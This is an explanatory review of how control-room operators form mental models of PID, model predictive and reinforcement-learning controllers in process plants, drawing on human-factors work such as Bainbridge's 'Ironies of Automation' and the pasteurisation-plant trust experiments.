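# Operators' mental models and the explainability of reinforcement-learning controllers in industry

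## Control rooms, controllers and learned policies

Refineries, chemical works, power stations and water treatment plants run mostly under automatic control. Computers read the instruments and adjust valves, pumps and heaters around the clock, while a few operators supervise them from a control room. Operators can supervise a controller only if they can predict roughly what it will do. They base these predictions on a mental model, which is their own simplified account of how the controller and the process work. A controller's explainability is the extent to which people can form an accurate mental model.

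Reinforcement learning (RL) makes it harder for operators to understand a controller. It produces the controller by trial and error, guided by a numerical score, whereas older methods start from a fixed formula or an engineer's equations for the plant. The result is usually a neural network, and people can't read its weights as a description of the plant or the control strategy. How much this matters depends on what operators do in their daily work and what older controllers offer them.

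### The operator's job

An operator's console may cover a hundred or more control loops, each made up of a measurement, a controller and something the controller moves. Most of the time the operator watches. They also change targets when the production plan changes, widen or tighten the limits a controller must work within, answer alarms, and deal with upsets such as a failed pump or a batch of unusual feedstock. Some work is still manual where automation has never performed well enough. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) reports that operators at one Japanese purification tower used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes.

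Operators can also switch a controller to manual and set the valve themselves. They may mistakenly turn off a controller that was handling a disturbance correctly, or leave one running while it drives the plant into trouble. They often have only minutes to decide, with several alarms sounding and no time to consult the engineer who built the controller.

### Three layers on a heated tank

In a simple example, a tank holds 1,000 litres of water. Cold water enters at 100 litres a minute and 20 °C, a steam coil heats it, and it should leave at 60 °C. The tank temperature is the controlled variable, the quantity the controller is meant to keep at a target. The target, 60 °C, is the setpoint. The heat from the steam is the manipulated variable, the quantity the controller changes. The temperature of the incoming water is a disturbance, a quantity that affects the tank but that the controller cannot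 change. Constraints are limits the plant must stay within, here a maximum of 90 °C in the tank and 500 kW from the steam supply. At this flow, each degree of warming takes about 7 kW, so holding 60 °C takes about 280 kW.

The bottom layer consists of PID controllers, named after their three terms (proportional, integral, derivative). With $e(t)$ for the error, setpoint minus measured temperature, the law for the heat input $u$ is

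$$u(t) = u_0 + K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

where $u_0$ is the starting heat input and the three gains $K$ are numbers that an engineer tunes. Suppose the incoming water cools to 15 °C. With the proportional term alone, at a gain of 20 kW per degree, the tank settles at 58.7 °C and stays there, because extra heat flows only while some error remains. The integral term accumulates that leftover error and keeps raising the heat until the temperature is back at 60 °C, which now takes 315 kW. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and damps the swings. Operators can carry a serviceable version of all this in their heads: too cold, more steam; still too cold, more steam again.

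Model predictive control (MPC) usually sits one layer up. PID loops stay underneath and hold flows at whatever values MPC sets. MPC needs a process model, the equations that relate controlled variables to manipulated variables and disturbances. For the tank, in steps of one minute, a good enough model is

$$\hat T_{k+1} = \hat T_k + \frac{T^{\mathrm{in}}_k - \hat T_k}{10} + \frac{u_k}{70}$$

with temperatures in degrees, heat in kilowatts, and a hat on temperatures that the model predicts. Every minute the MPC program takes fresh measurements, predicts the temperature over, say, the next 30 minutes for possible sequences of heat inputs, and finds the sequence with the lowest cost

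$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{30}\left(\hat T_{k+i} - 60\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=0}^{29}\left(u_{k+i} - u_{k+i-1}\right)^2$$

among those that keep $\hat T \le 90$ and $0 \le u \le 500$. The first sum penalises distance from the setpoint, the second penalises abrupt changes of heat, and the weight $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. The program then applies only the first move of the best sequence. A minute later it measures again and repeats the whole calculation, so that an imperfect prediction does limited harm.

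MPC responds differently from PID when the cold water arrives. If the plant measures the inlet temperature, the model predicts a loss of half a degree in the first minute and five degrees eventually, and MPC raises the heat before the tank cools. This looks odd to an operator used to PID, since the steam increases while the temperature is exactly on target. Such moves are harder to follow on a real unit, where many variables affect each other, and operators do have trouble with them. Paz Ramos and Busboom (2025), in *Systematic Review of Reinforcement Learning in Process Industries*, nonetheless describe MPC as the long-dominant method for processes with several interacting variables and constraints. They identify the model as its weak point, because it is often expensive to maintain and hard to carry over to new operating conditions.

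The safety shutdown system is separate from both layers. It has its own thermometer, its own valve on the steam line and a fixed rule, called an interlock, such as closing the valve at 95 °C. It does no optimising, and neither PID nor MPC can override it.

### What a reinforcement-learning controller is

RL describes the same tank in different words. The state is what the controller needs to know at a given moment: the tank temperature, the inlet temperature and the present heat input. The action is the new heat input. The reward is a number that scores each step, and the policy is the rule that turns states into actions. An engineer who wants the same behaviour as from the MPC above can reuse its cost with the sign reversed:

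$$r_t = -\left(T_{t+1} - 60\right)^2 - \lambda\left(u_t - u_{t-1}\right)^2$$

Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected discounted reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. With one-minute steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 minutes away counts 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. Control engineers often prefer to minimise a cost, which is mathematically equivalent to maximising a reward. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) present the entire theory in terms of costs in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*.

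$\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over all possible outcomes, which is a weakness for a plant because a policy can score very well on average and still overheat the tank once a year. Extensions of RL that add constraints mostly have the same problem. Bloor and colleagues point out that the standard constrained formulation keeps the expected amount of violation below a threshold, whereas process plants typically need limits to hold at every time step, both during and after training.

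Trial and error on a live plant would at best spoil product, so engineers usually train the policy in a simulator. The most common family of methods in Paz Ramos and Busboom's review, used in about a third of the studies, includes actor-critic methods, which typically use two neural networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the long-run reward from taking a given action in a given state. The actor starts out behaving more or less at random. It tries a heat input, with some random variation added to explore other actions, and the simulator returns the next state and the reward. The algorithm moves the critic's estimate towards the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the critic's estimate for the next state, then adjusts the actor's weights to favour actions with higher estimates. After many repetitions, the engineers stop training and freeze the weights.

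Normally only the actor is installed in the plant. It converts measurements into a heat input, without forecasting or searching among alternatives at that moment. In *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024) explain that RL does its heavy computation beforehand and almost none in operation, while optimisation-based control such as MPC does the reverse. They call constraint handling straightforward for optimisation-based control and immature for RL. They also say that a trained policy is optimal only if the training environment is identical to the plant. Because the two are never quite identical, some teams continue training after installation. Bloor and colleagues describe an acidity controller for open algae ponds that its developers first trained on records from a PID controller and then retuned daily on the real process.

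For anyone who has to explain the controller, the important point is what stays behind. The simulator embodied knowledge of how the tank responds to heat, and the critic held a forecast of sorts. Neither is in the control room unless somebody decides to keep it there. The frozen actor may also have a memory. Where instruments miss part of the true state, Bloor and colleagues note, the policy has to work from the history of measurements and actions. Two moments that look identical on the operator's screen can then lead to different actions. (The integral term of a PID controller has this property too, but there the memory is a single number.)

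A plant can also use RL without having a neural network control the valves directly. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (2025) divides the field into work that tunes existing controllers and work that learns a policy directly. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, 2026) falls between the two, using RL to find good operating parameters and an ordinary PID controller to apply them on a simulated industrial benchmark. Other designs use a learned policy to schedule setpoints for an MPC. When RL only tunes the controller, the operator still works with a PID loop, though its gains were chosen by an unfamiliar method. With setpoint scheduling, the individual control moves remain conventional, but the operator may not understand why the setpoint changed.

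### Policies people can read, and explanations added afterwards

Suppose that training on the tank had produced this rule:

$$u = 280 + 7\,(20 - T^{\mathrm{in}}) + 20\,(60 - T)$$

This equation is an interpretable policy, meaning one that a person can read directly. Each degree of cooling at the inlet adds 7 kW and each degree of shortfall in the tank adds 20 kW, which fully describes how the controller chooses. A neural policy might behave almost identically, but a person could not read it this way. A separate method can produce a post-hoc explanation of the neural policy, such as a bar chart that attributes most of an extra 35 kW to the cold inlet, but that explanation can be wrong. Its fidelity is how closely it matches what the policy does. Fidelity is not an issue for the equation, because the controller runs the equation itself.

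A small decision tree trained to imitate a neural policy is an interpretable policy if engineers install it as the controller. If they install the network instead and show operators the tree, the tree is a post-hoc explanation, and it misleads operators wherever it fails to match the network. Both approaches are used in process control. Paz Ramos and Busboom cite a learned controller that decides when to inject cold diluent into a styrene reactor to prevent a runaway reaction. Its developers explained it with decision trees and with Shapley values, a method of dividing credit among inputs. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) takes the interpretable-policy approach and uses RL to improve operation recipes, on the grounds that people still operate or supervise most chemical processes. It demonstrates this on a simulated industrial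 polymerisation reactor.

Readable equations also have limits. The equation above gives the heat for any pair of temperatures, but to predict what the tank will do next, the reader also needs some understanding of the process. An equation with forty terms would be technically readable but hard to follow.

People often claim that a method makes a controller "explainable" without specifying whom it helps, but different people need different explanations. Suppose the controller halves the steam at three in the morning while the tank reads 60 °C. The operator needs to know within a minute or two whether this is normal, where the temperature is heading, and what state the process would be in if they switched to manual. The control engineer, who arrives the next day, needs to find the cause, which might be a faulty sensor, a badly chosen weight in the reward, or a situation missing from the simulator.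 They also need a way to fix it, with some assurance that the fix will not spoil the controller's behaviour elsewhere. The safety assessor has little use for an account of that night. They need to know whether any combination of readings, including those from a broken thermometer, could lead the controller to drive the tank past its limit, and whether the shutdown system would catch it if so. A chart of input credits might help the operator a little and the engineer more, but it gives the assessor almost nothing.

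### How far reinforcement learning has got

In 2024 Lawrence and colleagues judged that RL had rarely been applied to physical systems in process control. The applications they found mostly tuned PID controllers or handled problems with few variables, and the usual test rig was connected tanks in a laboratory. They attributed this to the amount of data RL needs, open questions about convergence and stability, and the engineering effort required.

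Paz Ramos and Busboom broadly agree in their later review. From 192 records they kept 62 studies, 51.6 per cent of them on process control and about a fifth on scheduling, and found that most relied mainly on simulation. Their literature stops at 2024, so the review is a second opinion on the same period rather than an update. But in October 2025 Bloor and colleagues also saw a persistent gap between simulation studies and industrial deployment. In 2026 *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* reported on a real deployment at a research factory and warned of additional technical, organisational and economic difficulties in production plants.

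Academic reviews probably undercount what companies do. Paz Ramos and Busboom searched two databases of peer-reviewed work in English, where companies don't usually announce new controllers. The trade press reports that the Japanese tower has run under a learned policy for more than four years, following a 35-day trial in early 2022, well before the 2024 survey appeared. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* describes several RL controllers at work on a Saudi gas-treatment unit. Both accounts rest on company statements, and Yokogawa supplied both installations. They are enough to show that learned policies can run production equipment for long periods, but they are much weaker evidence on whether a well-maintained conventional controller would have done as well. Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied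 Control*, find that comparison hard to make in general because existing evaluations are often narrow or rest on inconsistent assumptions.

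## How operators form a mental model of a controller

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a small-scale model of the world in their heads and test actions on it before taking them. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with technical systems, later applied the idea to machines. An operator who thinks "if I close this valve, the level upstream will start to rise in a few minutes" is using such a model. The model contains no equations and may be partly wrong, but it can still be good enough for the job.

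Donald Norman, who studied how people use computers and everyday devices, stressed in the 1980s that mental models are untidy. People forget parts of them, confuse similar devices, and keep habits that once seemed to help. He also distinguished the user's model from the designer's conceptual model. A correct drawing of the control loop in the manual therefore doesn't show what the operator believes.

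Jens Rasmussen, at the Risø laboratory in Denmark, sorted operators' behaviour into three kinds. Skill-based behaviour is practised and almost automatic. In rule-based behaviour, the operator recognises a familiar situation and applies the known response. Knowledge-based behaviour depends most on the mental model, because no rule fits and the operator has to reason from an understanding of how the plant works.

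Neville Moray, who took part in several of the experiments described below, treated the mental model as a simplification that lumps many states of the plant together. Mathematicians call a simplification that still predicts correctly a homomorphism. Suppose an action $u$ takes the plant from state $x$ to state $f(x,u)$. Let $h$ turn a full state into the operator's coarse version of it, and let $g$ be the operator's rule for what happens next. The simplified model predicts without error when

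$$h\big(f(x,u)\big) = g\big(h(x),u\big)$$

so that simplifying first and then predicting gives the same answer as waiting and then simplifying. Take an operator who sorts the heated tank into "too cold", "on target" and "too hot". At 60 °C with 280 kW of heat, the tank stays on target if the incoming water is at 20 °C and cools if the water is at 15 °C. Both cases count as "on target", so no rule that uses only those three labels can get both right. The operator has to add the inlet temperature to the model.

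### The plant and the controller

Operators need a mental model of the plant and a separate one of its controller. For the tank, the plant model might include the fact that 35 kW of extra heat raises the temperature by five degrees, with most of the rise in the first half hour. The controller model covers when the controller will add that heat. MPC adds it sooner than PID if the plant measures the inlet temperature.

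An operator needs to understand both the plant and the controller. Someone who knows only the plant can run the tank by hand, but can't tell whether the controller is about to fix a problem, and may end up working against it. Knowing the controller lets an operator predict that the steam valve will open, but judging whether it should, and knowing what to do after switching to manual, also requires understanding the plant.

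Operators need mental models of both the plant and the controller to read the trends on the screen, because the trends show the combined effect of the two. If scale slowly builds up on the steam coil, for example, the controller opens the valve a little further each week and the temperature stays at 60 °C. Bainbridge (1983) warned in *Ironies of Automation* that automatic control can hide a failure in this way until the trend is beyond control. An operator can catch the scale early only by knowing how far the valve normally opens at this flow.

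### How the model forms

Operators get their first mental model of a controller from training and written procedures, which name the equipment, give normal values and list what to do in foreseeable situations. Bainbridge doubted that these teach much without practice. She argued that people understand little of what they learn in a classroom until they use it, and forget much of the rest because they never have to recall it.

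Operators learn the rest by watching the controller and predicting what it will do. A new operator on the tank sees the steam rise after several temperature dips and begins to expect it. Then the steam rises while the tank reads exactly 60 °C. Either the controller is faulty or the operator's model of it is wrong. The operator checks the inlet temperature, sees it falling, and concludes that the controller also responds to incoming water. If the display didn't show the inlet temperature, the operator would learn only that the controller sometimes does odd things.

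*Neural Networks for Modeling and Control of Particle Accelerators* (Edelen, Biedron and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar cycle among accelerator operators. They start from how the machine should behave in theory, add what they observe, plan a series of actions, check the outcome against their expectations and revise. They remember earlier settings and return to ones that worked. With long experience, they can often predict the effect of a combination they have never seen, without solving equations. This description fits the tank example too, though it comes from engineers who wanted to automate the work and did not measure what operators know.

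Operators can learn things about the plant by intervening that they can't learn by watching. When they move a valve themselves, they know what caused the change that follows. Under good automatic control, the temperature barely moves, so they see few causes and effects to learn from. But they learn nothing new about the controller during manual operation, because it is off. An operator who always takes over at the first surprise never finds out whether the controller would have handled it.

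### Why one loop is easy and a whole unit is hard

A single PID loop suits this kind of learning. It has one measurement, one target and one valve. The operator can predict a move, see it on the same trend display and find out within minutes whether the prediction was right.

Even a PID loop can surprise people. If the steam supply stays at its maximum for a long time while the tank is too cold, the integral term keeps accumulating error. Without protection against this, the controller keeps heating at full power after the tank has passed 60 °C. An operator whose whole model is "too cold, more steam" will be baffled by this until they learn that the controller also responds to past error.

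Interactions between variables are harder to understand. With five controlled and five manipulated variables, there are up to 25 responses, each with its own size and speed, and a controller may use several at once. Edelen and colleagues argue that people can follow only a handful of inputs and act on only a few. They write that people are comfortable with timescales from hundreds of milliseconds to tens of minutes, and that mixed fast and slow effects make it very difficult to isolate the relevant ones.

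Delay can lead operators to learn something false. In an old study of paper machines, *The interaction between human and automatic control*, Attwood observed operators adjusting the flow of pulp to change the weight of the paper. When they took a sample three or four minutes later, they often found only half the change they wanted and adjusted again. The second adjustment was unnecessary, and they later had to undo it.

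Such an error can be large. Suppose the tank is at 55 °C and the operator, in manual, adds 35 kW, the correct amount to bring it to 60 °C. After four minutes the temperature has risen only 1.7 degrees. An operator who takes this for the full effect will conclude that each degree needs 20 kW, when it actually needs 7 kW. They will then add another 67 kW, and the tank will heat towards 69.5 °C.

Better instruments help only if operators use them. One of Attwood's machines had a gauge that gave an immediate reading of the paper's weight before coating, but the operators made little or no use of it. Attwood suggests that nobody was particularly interested in the reading because the operator's job was to keep the total weight, including the coating, constant.

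Rare events cause a different problem because operators see too few examples of them. If an upset happens once every two years and five crews share the shifts equally, each crew meets it about once in ten years. Operators who have supervised a controller for years may have an excellent model of its ordinary behavior but almost no idea how it behaves in that upset.

### How the model fails

An automation surprise is an action by an automatic system that its user did not expect. It may be harmless, like the early steam on the cold night, but it takes up time and often leads people to intervene. A common cause is mode error, in which the operator does something that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. Suppose the operator thinks the tank's controller is in automatic when it is in manual, and lowers the setpoint to 55 °C. The new number appears on the screen, but the heat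 stays at 280 kW. The operator may understand both the plant and the controller and be wrong only about which mode is active.

Loss of manual skill takes longer to appear. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. Without practice, operators get worse at judging how much to adjust and when. An unpractised operator who takes over can therefore make the process swing, and then has trouble telling whether the original fault or their own adjustments are the cause.

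People are "out of the loop" when they have been watching for so long that they no longer have a current picture of the process. Even someone with excellent general knowledge can lose track of recent specifics, such as which tank is filling, what the last shift changed and what ought to happen next. Bainbridge reports that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time to prepare.

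### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* combines these failures into an argument against having the computer do the routine work while a person stands by for emergencies.

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the remainder to the operator. Mostly this means monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires manual skill, knowledge of the process and an up-to-date picture of its state.
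3. People keep these through regular use. An operator who only monitors will gradually lose them, and one who has never run the plant by hand will not acquire them properly.
4. Takeovers tend to come when something is already wrong, so they demand more skill than ordinary operation.
5. Monitoring is unreliable as well. Even highly motivated people lose concentration after roughly 30 minutes of watching a display that hardly changes. Alarms have to do it for them, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail.
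6. If the computer considers more variables than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can't check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. They can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Yet the plant may have installed the computer precisely because human judgement was not good enough.

Bainbridge concludes that the "human monitor has been given an impossible task," because only someone in active control could do it.

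The paper draws on other people's experiments and on anecdotes, and does not test the argument as a whole. In one anecdote, managers at a plant had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. The fifth step seems the most open to question, since it is based on experiments on people watching for rare signals, while console operators also change targets, answer alarms and deal with small upsets. Bainbridge accepts that frequent alarms give operators plenty of practice. Her argument therefore applies most strongly to very reliable automation, and she suggests that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

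She also does not claim that manual control is generally better. She cites flight-control work by Ephrath and Young in which people did better by hand on a single loop but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator.

The sixth step matters most for learned controllers. Bainbridge argues that if operators must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods, criteria and a pace they can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision can't trace it back to the point of disagreement. A neural policy fails this requirement. MPC meets it only partly, because an engineer can inspect the forecast and limits behind a move, but nobody can redo the optimisation in their head every minute.

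Bainbridge's remedies include a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. Simulators can't reproduce unforeseen faults, so she wants training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of set responses. She also finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend the point to the discipline itself, arguing that training, procedures and design, like automation, can worsen the problem they are supposed to reduce.

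### The pasteurisation-plant experiments

From the late 1980s, Moray, Bonnie Muir and John Lee studied when people hand control to an automatic system and when they take it back. They used a computer simulation of a milk pasteuriser, in which raw milk flows into a vat and a pump sends it through a heater. In the version Muir and Moray used, milk between 70 and 85 °C counts as product, cooler milk is heated again, and hotter milk burns and goes to waste.

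In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, participants could run each of two pumps and a heater automatically or by hand. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and the experimenters introduced pump faults on trials 26 and 40. Participants' trust fell after faults and rose after good performance, but failures changed it more than successes did.

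John Lee's *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992) reports four experiments with the simulated plant. In the first, a fault affected trust over several trials, whether the fault was transient or continuous. In the second, Lee also asked participants how confident they were in their own manual control. A time-series model using trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias for or against automation accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much they used the three automatic controllers. A third experiment, with different faults, gave a similar result. This is good evidence that people compare the automation with themselves, and that distrust alone doesn't explain why they take over from it.

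*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two related experiments. Participants' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and even small faults reduced that trust. Participants used the automation when they trusted it and took over when they didn't. They also monitored trusted automation less, which agrees with Lee's fourth experiment, where participants checked untrusted controllers more often. Monitoring less is a sensible way to save effort, but it makes an operator less likely to notice that a trusted controller has changed.

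In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Jieun Lee rebuilt the task and repeated the 1996 work with twelve male students at a Japanese university, more than the original had. After at least eight training sessions, they ran the plant four times under each of nine combinations of pump and display behaviour. The pump delivered the flow they asked for, 10 per cent too much, or a randomly varying amount, and its display was accurate, 10 per cent too high, or randomly wrong. The participants ran the heater by hand and could switch the pump between manual and automatic.

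Lee excluded three participants who crashed the plant by letting the vat run empty. The remaining nine rated their trust at 83 out of 100 on average with an accurate display and 75 with a randomly wrong one. Errors in what the pump actually did had no clear overall effect on trust, whereas Muir and Moray had found that both kinds of fault affected it. Lee suggests that the faults may have been harder to see in the new plant because its pump ran at about 20 litres a second by default, against 80 in the display of the original plant.

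Trust again correlated with use of the automatic pump, but only moderately (0.31). That figure pools 324 ratings from nine people, so it is less reliable than one based on 324 independent ratings. Three of the nine used only manual control of the pump and another three used only automatic, whatever the fault. Neither choice was clearly a mistake, because average scores stayed between 88 and 96 per cent in every condition.

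The interviews afterwards showed that nine of the twelve students had noticed something was wrong but couldn't say how the pump errors differed from the display errors. An operator needs to know the difference because correcting the pump's output fixes a pump error but creates a fault if only the display is wrong.

The experiments provide less evidence about how understanding develops. Muir had expected trust to rest first on predictability, meaning that people can anticipate what the machine does from moment to moment, then on dependability, and finally on faith in how it will behave in new situations. The 1996 experiments showed the reverse order. In Jieun Lee's replication, dependability was the best predictor of trust at every stage, but that result is also fragile because there were only nine participants and the ratings overlapped heavily. In the questionnaire, which Lee adapted from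 Muir and Moray, participants also rated how predictable they found the pump, which does not test whether they could predict it.

### Calibrated trust

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, says that trust in automated driving should match what the automation can do. In a control room, calibrated trust means relying on a controller to the extent that it performs well in the situation at hand.

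Operators can trust a controller too much or too little. Overreliance, which Parasuraman and Riley call misuse, means leaving a controller in charge when it can't cope. They connect it with monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse means neglecting automation that would have done better than the operator. Lee and See give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers. Operators who switch off MPC may be another case, though switching off a controller that is performing badly is good judgement.

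The words "in the situation at hand" are important because a controller that does well on average can still be dangerous in rare situations. Suppose a controller mishandles 1% of disturbances when its sensors work and 60% when the inlet thermometer has failed, while an operator working by hand mishandles 5% in either case. If the thermometer has failed in 1% of disturbances, the controller mishandles about 1.6% overall, so an operator who always leaves it on will do better than one who always takes over. An operator who takes over only when the thermometer has failed will do best. To do that, they need to know that the controller depends on this thermometer, so a general feeling of trust isn't enough.

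### From older automation to learned controllers

Even in 2026, few studies directly examine how control-room operators understand learned controllers, and most of what researchers can say is inferred from older automation. People may now use automation more than an older study found. Jieun Lee's participants ran the pump of a simulated plant automatically 63.9 per cent of the time, against 11.67 per cent in the original study. Lee suggests that people have become more used to automation since the 1980s, but also that the manual task was hard and may have undermined participants' confidence. The two studies also differed in participants' nationality and in details of the simulated plant, so the comparison can't establish a trend, though it is a reason to watch for overreliance in newer operators.

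The cycle of predicting, being surprised and revising should still work with a frozen neural policy if similar situations produce similar actions often enough for the operator to notice. It becomes less dependable if the policy also responds to a history that the operator can't see. When developers retune a policy every day, as with the algae-pond controller mentioned earlier, even an accurate mental model can go out of date. Experiments with explanations of RL agents address part of this problem by testing whether people's predictions improve.

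### What a useful mental model must allow

An operator's mental model of a controller can be incomplete, as long as it lets the operator predict the controller's next action, recognise when the controller is in a situation it can't handle, and choose a safe intervention.

To predict the controller's next move, an operator needs to get the direction right and have a rough idea of the size and timing. If the water entering the tank cools by five degrees, the operator should expect about 35 kW more heat within a few minutes. A rise of 100 kW, or a fall, is then a reason to investigate. Without that expectation, the operator could easily miss either one among the other changes on a busy screen.

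To recognise the limits of a controller's competence, an operator must know something about what the controller depends on. Suppose a controller uses the readable rule from the previous section, $u = 280 + 7\,(20 - T^{\mathrm{in}}) + 20\,(60 - T)$, and the inlet thermometer breaks and reads 5 °C while the inlet water is still at 20 °C. The rule immediately raises the heat from 280 to 385 kW. As the tank warms, the last term cancels part of this increase, and the temperature settles at 63.9 °C. An operator who knows that the rule uses the inlet reading can compare it with another thermometer and find the fault. With a neural policy, the operator would also need to know whether training had included such a reading.

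Operators also need the plant model to choose a safe intervention. Many controllers hold their last output when switched to manual. If an operator correctly sees that the controller is wrong and switches to manual just after the thermometer breaks, the heat stays at 385 kW and the tank warms toward 75 °C, much hotter than if the faulty controller had been left running. The safe intervention is to switch to manual and set the heat back to 280 kW.

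## What operators make of model predictive control

Unlike a neural policy, MPC has an explicit process model that an engineer can print out and check. Vendors have sold MPC since the 1980s, but many operators still find it hard to follow, less because of the model itself than because of what the controller does with it. Lindscheid, Bremer and colleagues (2016), in *A Test Environment to Evaluate the Integration of Operators*, note that operators widely accept PID loops because cause and effect are clear, but sometimes partly or fully switch off MPC after a while.

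### The paper-machine example

*Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) describes a paper machine that dries a moving sheet with steam. The controlled variables are the sheet's moisture at the size press, a station partway along the machine, and at the reel, where the machine winds up the finished paper. The manipulated variables are the steam pressures in dryer sections 4 and 5. With single loops, section 4 controls the size-press moisture and section 5 controls the reel moisture. With model predictive control, one controller handles all four variables.

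A disturbance pushes both moistures off target. Under the single loops, the size-press moisture returns to its setpoint, but the section 5 pressure reaches its upper limit and the reel moisture stays off target. Under MPC, the pressure reaches the same limit. The controller then keeps adjusting section 4, so the size-press moisture ends up below its setpoint and the reel moisture gets closer to its own.

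Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the sheet arrives wetter and both moistures rise by 2 percentage points. Let $u_4$ and $u_5$ be the extra steam pressure in each section, in units of 10 psi, and suppose section 5 has only 5 psi left before its limit. The remaining errors are

$$m_{\text{size}} = 2 - u_4, \qquad m_{\text{reel}} = 2 - 0.5\,u_4 - u_5, \qquad u_5 \le 0.5$$

The single loops add 20 psi in section 4 and 5 psi in section 5. The size-press moisture is then on target and the reel is 0.5 points too wet. An MPC that minimises $m_{\text{size}}^2 + m_{\text{reel}}^2$ adds 22 psi in section 4, which leaves the size press 0.2 points too dry and the reel 0.4 points too wet. The sum of squares falls from 0.25 to 0.20. If the engineer gives the reel term four times the weight, the MPC adds 25 psi in section 4, which leaves the size press 0.5 points too dry and the reel 0.25 points too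 wet.

An operator used to single loops will probably see a controller that has overshot and failed to recover. In a single loop with an integral term, a lasting error while the valve can still move means something is wrong. Here the size-press moisture stays off target, although the section 4 steam is far from its limits, because another steam pressure, shown on a different trend, has reached its limit. An operator who cuts the section 4 steam to correct the error makes the reel wetter again.

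The process model in this example is two short equations, but knowing them isn't enough to predict what the controller will do. While section 5 still has room, a one-point rise in reel moisture alone leaves the section 4 steam unchanged, because section 5 compensates. Once section 5 is at its limit, the same rise makes MPC (with equal weights) add 4 psi in section 4, even though the equations are the same. An operator who has learned the controller's behavior by watching it has learned it for one set of limits, and that behavior can change when the controller reaches another limit.

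Forbes and colleagues expect some operators to understand this immediately, but many not to. Their judgement is based on practice rather than measurement, but the group includes people at Honeywell, which sells MPC, and Saudi Aramco, which uses it.

### Larger controllers

Refineries usually run MPC in two stages. Siang and O'Connor (2025), in *Explainable LP-MPC*, explain that a linear program first finds the most profitable steady state the limits allow. A linear program is an optimisation in which the costs and limits are all straight-line functions. The dynamic stage, which resembles the MPC on the heated tank, then moves the plant to that steady state. The best solution of a linear program lies at a corner where several limits meet. A small disturbance or a slightly different limit can move it to another corner, so the controller's strategy can change from one minute to the next.

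The linear program relies on a gain matrix, a table of how far each controlled variable eventually moves when each manipulated variable moves by one unit. Elnawawi (2020) points out in *Data Visualization for Large-Scale Model Predictive Control* that with two variables of each kind, someone looking for the cause of a change has at most three other variables to check. At the Burnaby refinery in Canada, the controller on the catalytic cracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products, has 44 inputs and 64 controlled variables. That makes 2,816 possible gains, although many are zero.

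Even the complete table does not show which limits are active. Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues explain in *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* that engineers therefore recalculate the gains for the current set of active limits. In the recalculated table, a gain may change sign or drop to zero. A manipulated variable can then move in the opposite direction to what the original table suggests, even though nothing is wrong with the model or the plant.

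### Why operators switch it off

Forbes and colleagues describe two bad outcomes when operators lose confidence in MPC. Some operators turn it off whenever they don't understand a move, and may leave it off for the rest of the shift. Others give it all responsibility and blame it for every problem in the process. These correspond to disuse and overreliance, and either can occur even when MPC performs well. Early faults do lasting damage to operators' confidence, because MPC often takes over work they used to do themselves and they watch it critically at first.

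Operators sometimes switch off a controller that is working correctly. Garg and Srinivasan (2024), in *Potential for Explainability in Industrially Deployed MPC*, describe an operator on an upstream unit whose MPC also accounts for downstream variables. The operator doesn't normally watch those variables, so the controller's moves seem to have no cause. Switching to manual then raises operating costs and adds to the operator's workload.

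In other cases the operator is right. Boder, a consultant with 39 years in the industry, lists several in *Switching off*. The designers may have left out a limit that matters to the people running the unit. The process model may have been wrong from the start, or may be out of date because the unit now runs at a different feed rate. Badly chosen weights can make MPC give up control of the wrong variable when it can't control them all, and a badly configured optimiser pushes the plant towards the wrong limits. Boder also accepts missed training as a legitimate reason, for example when someone returns from a long break to find a controller they have never seen.

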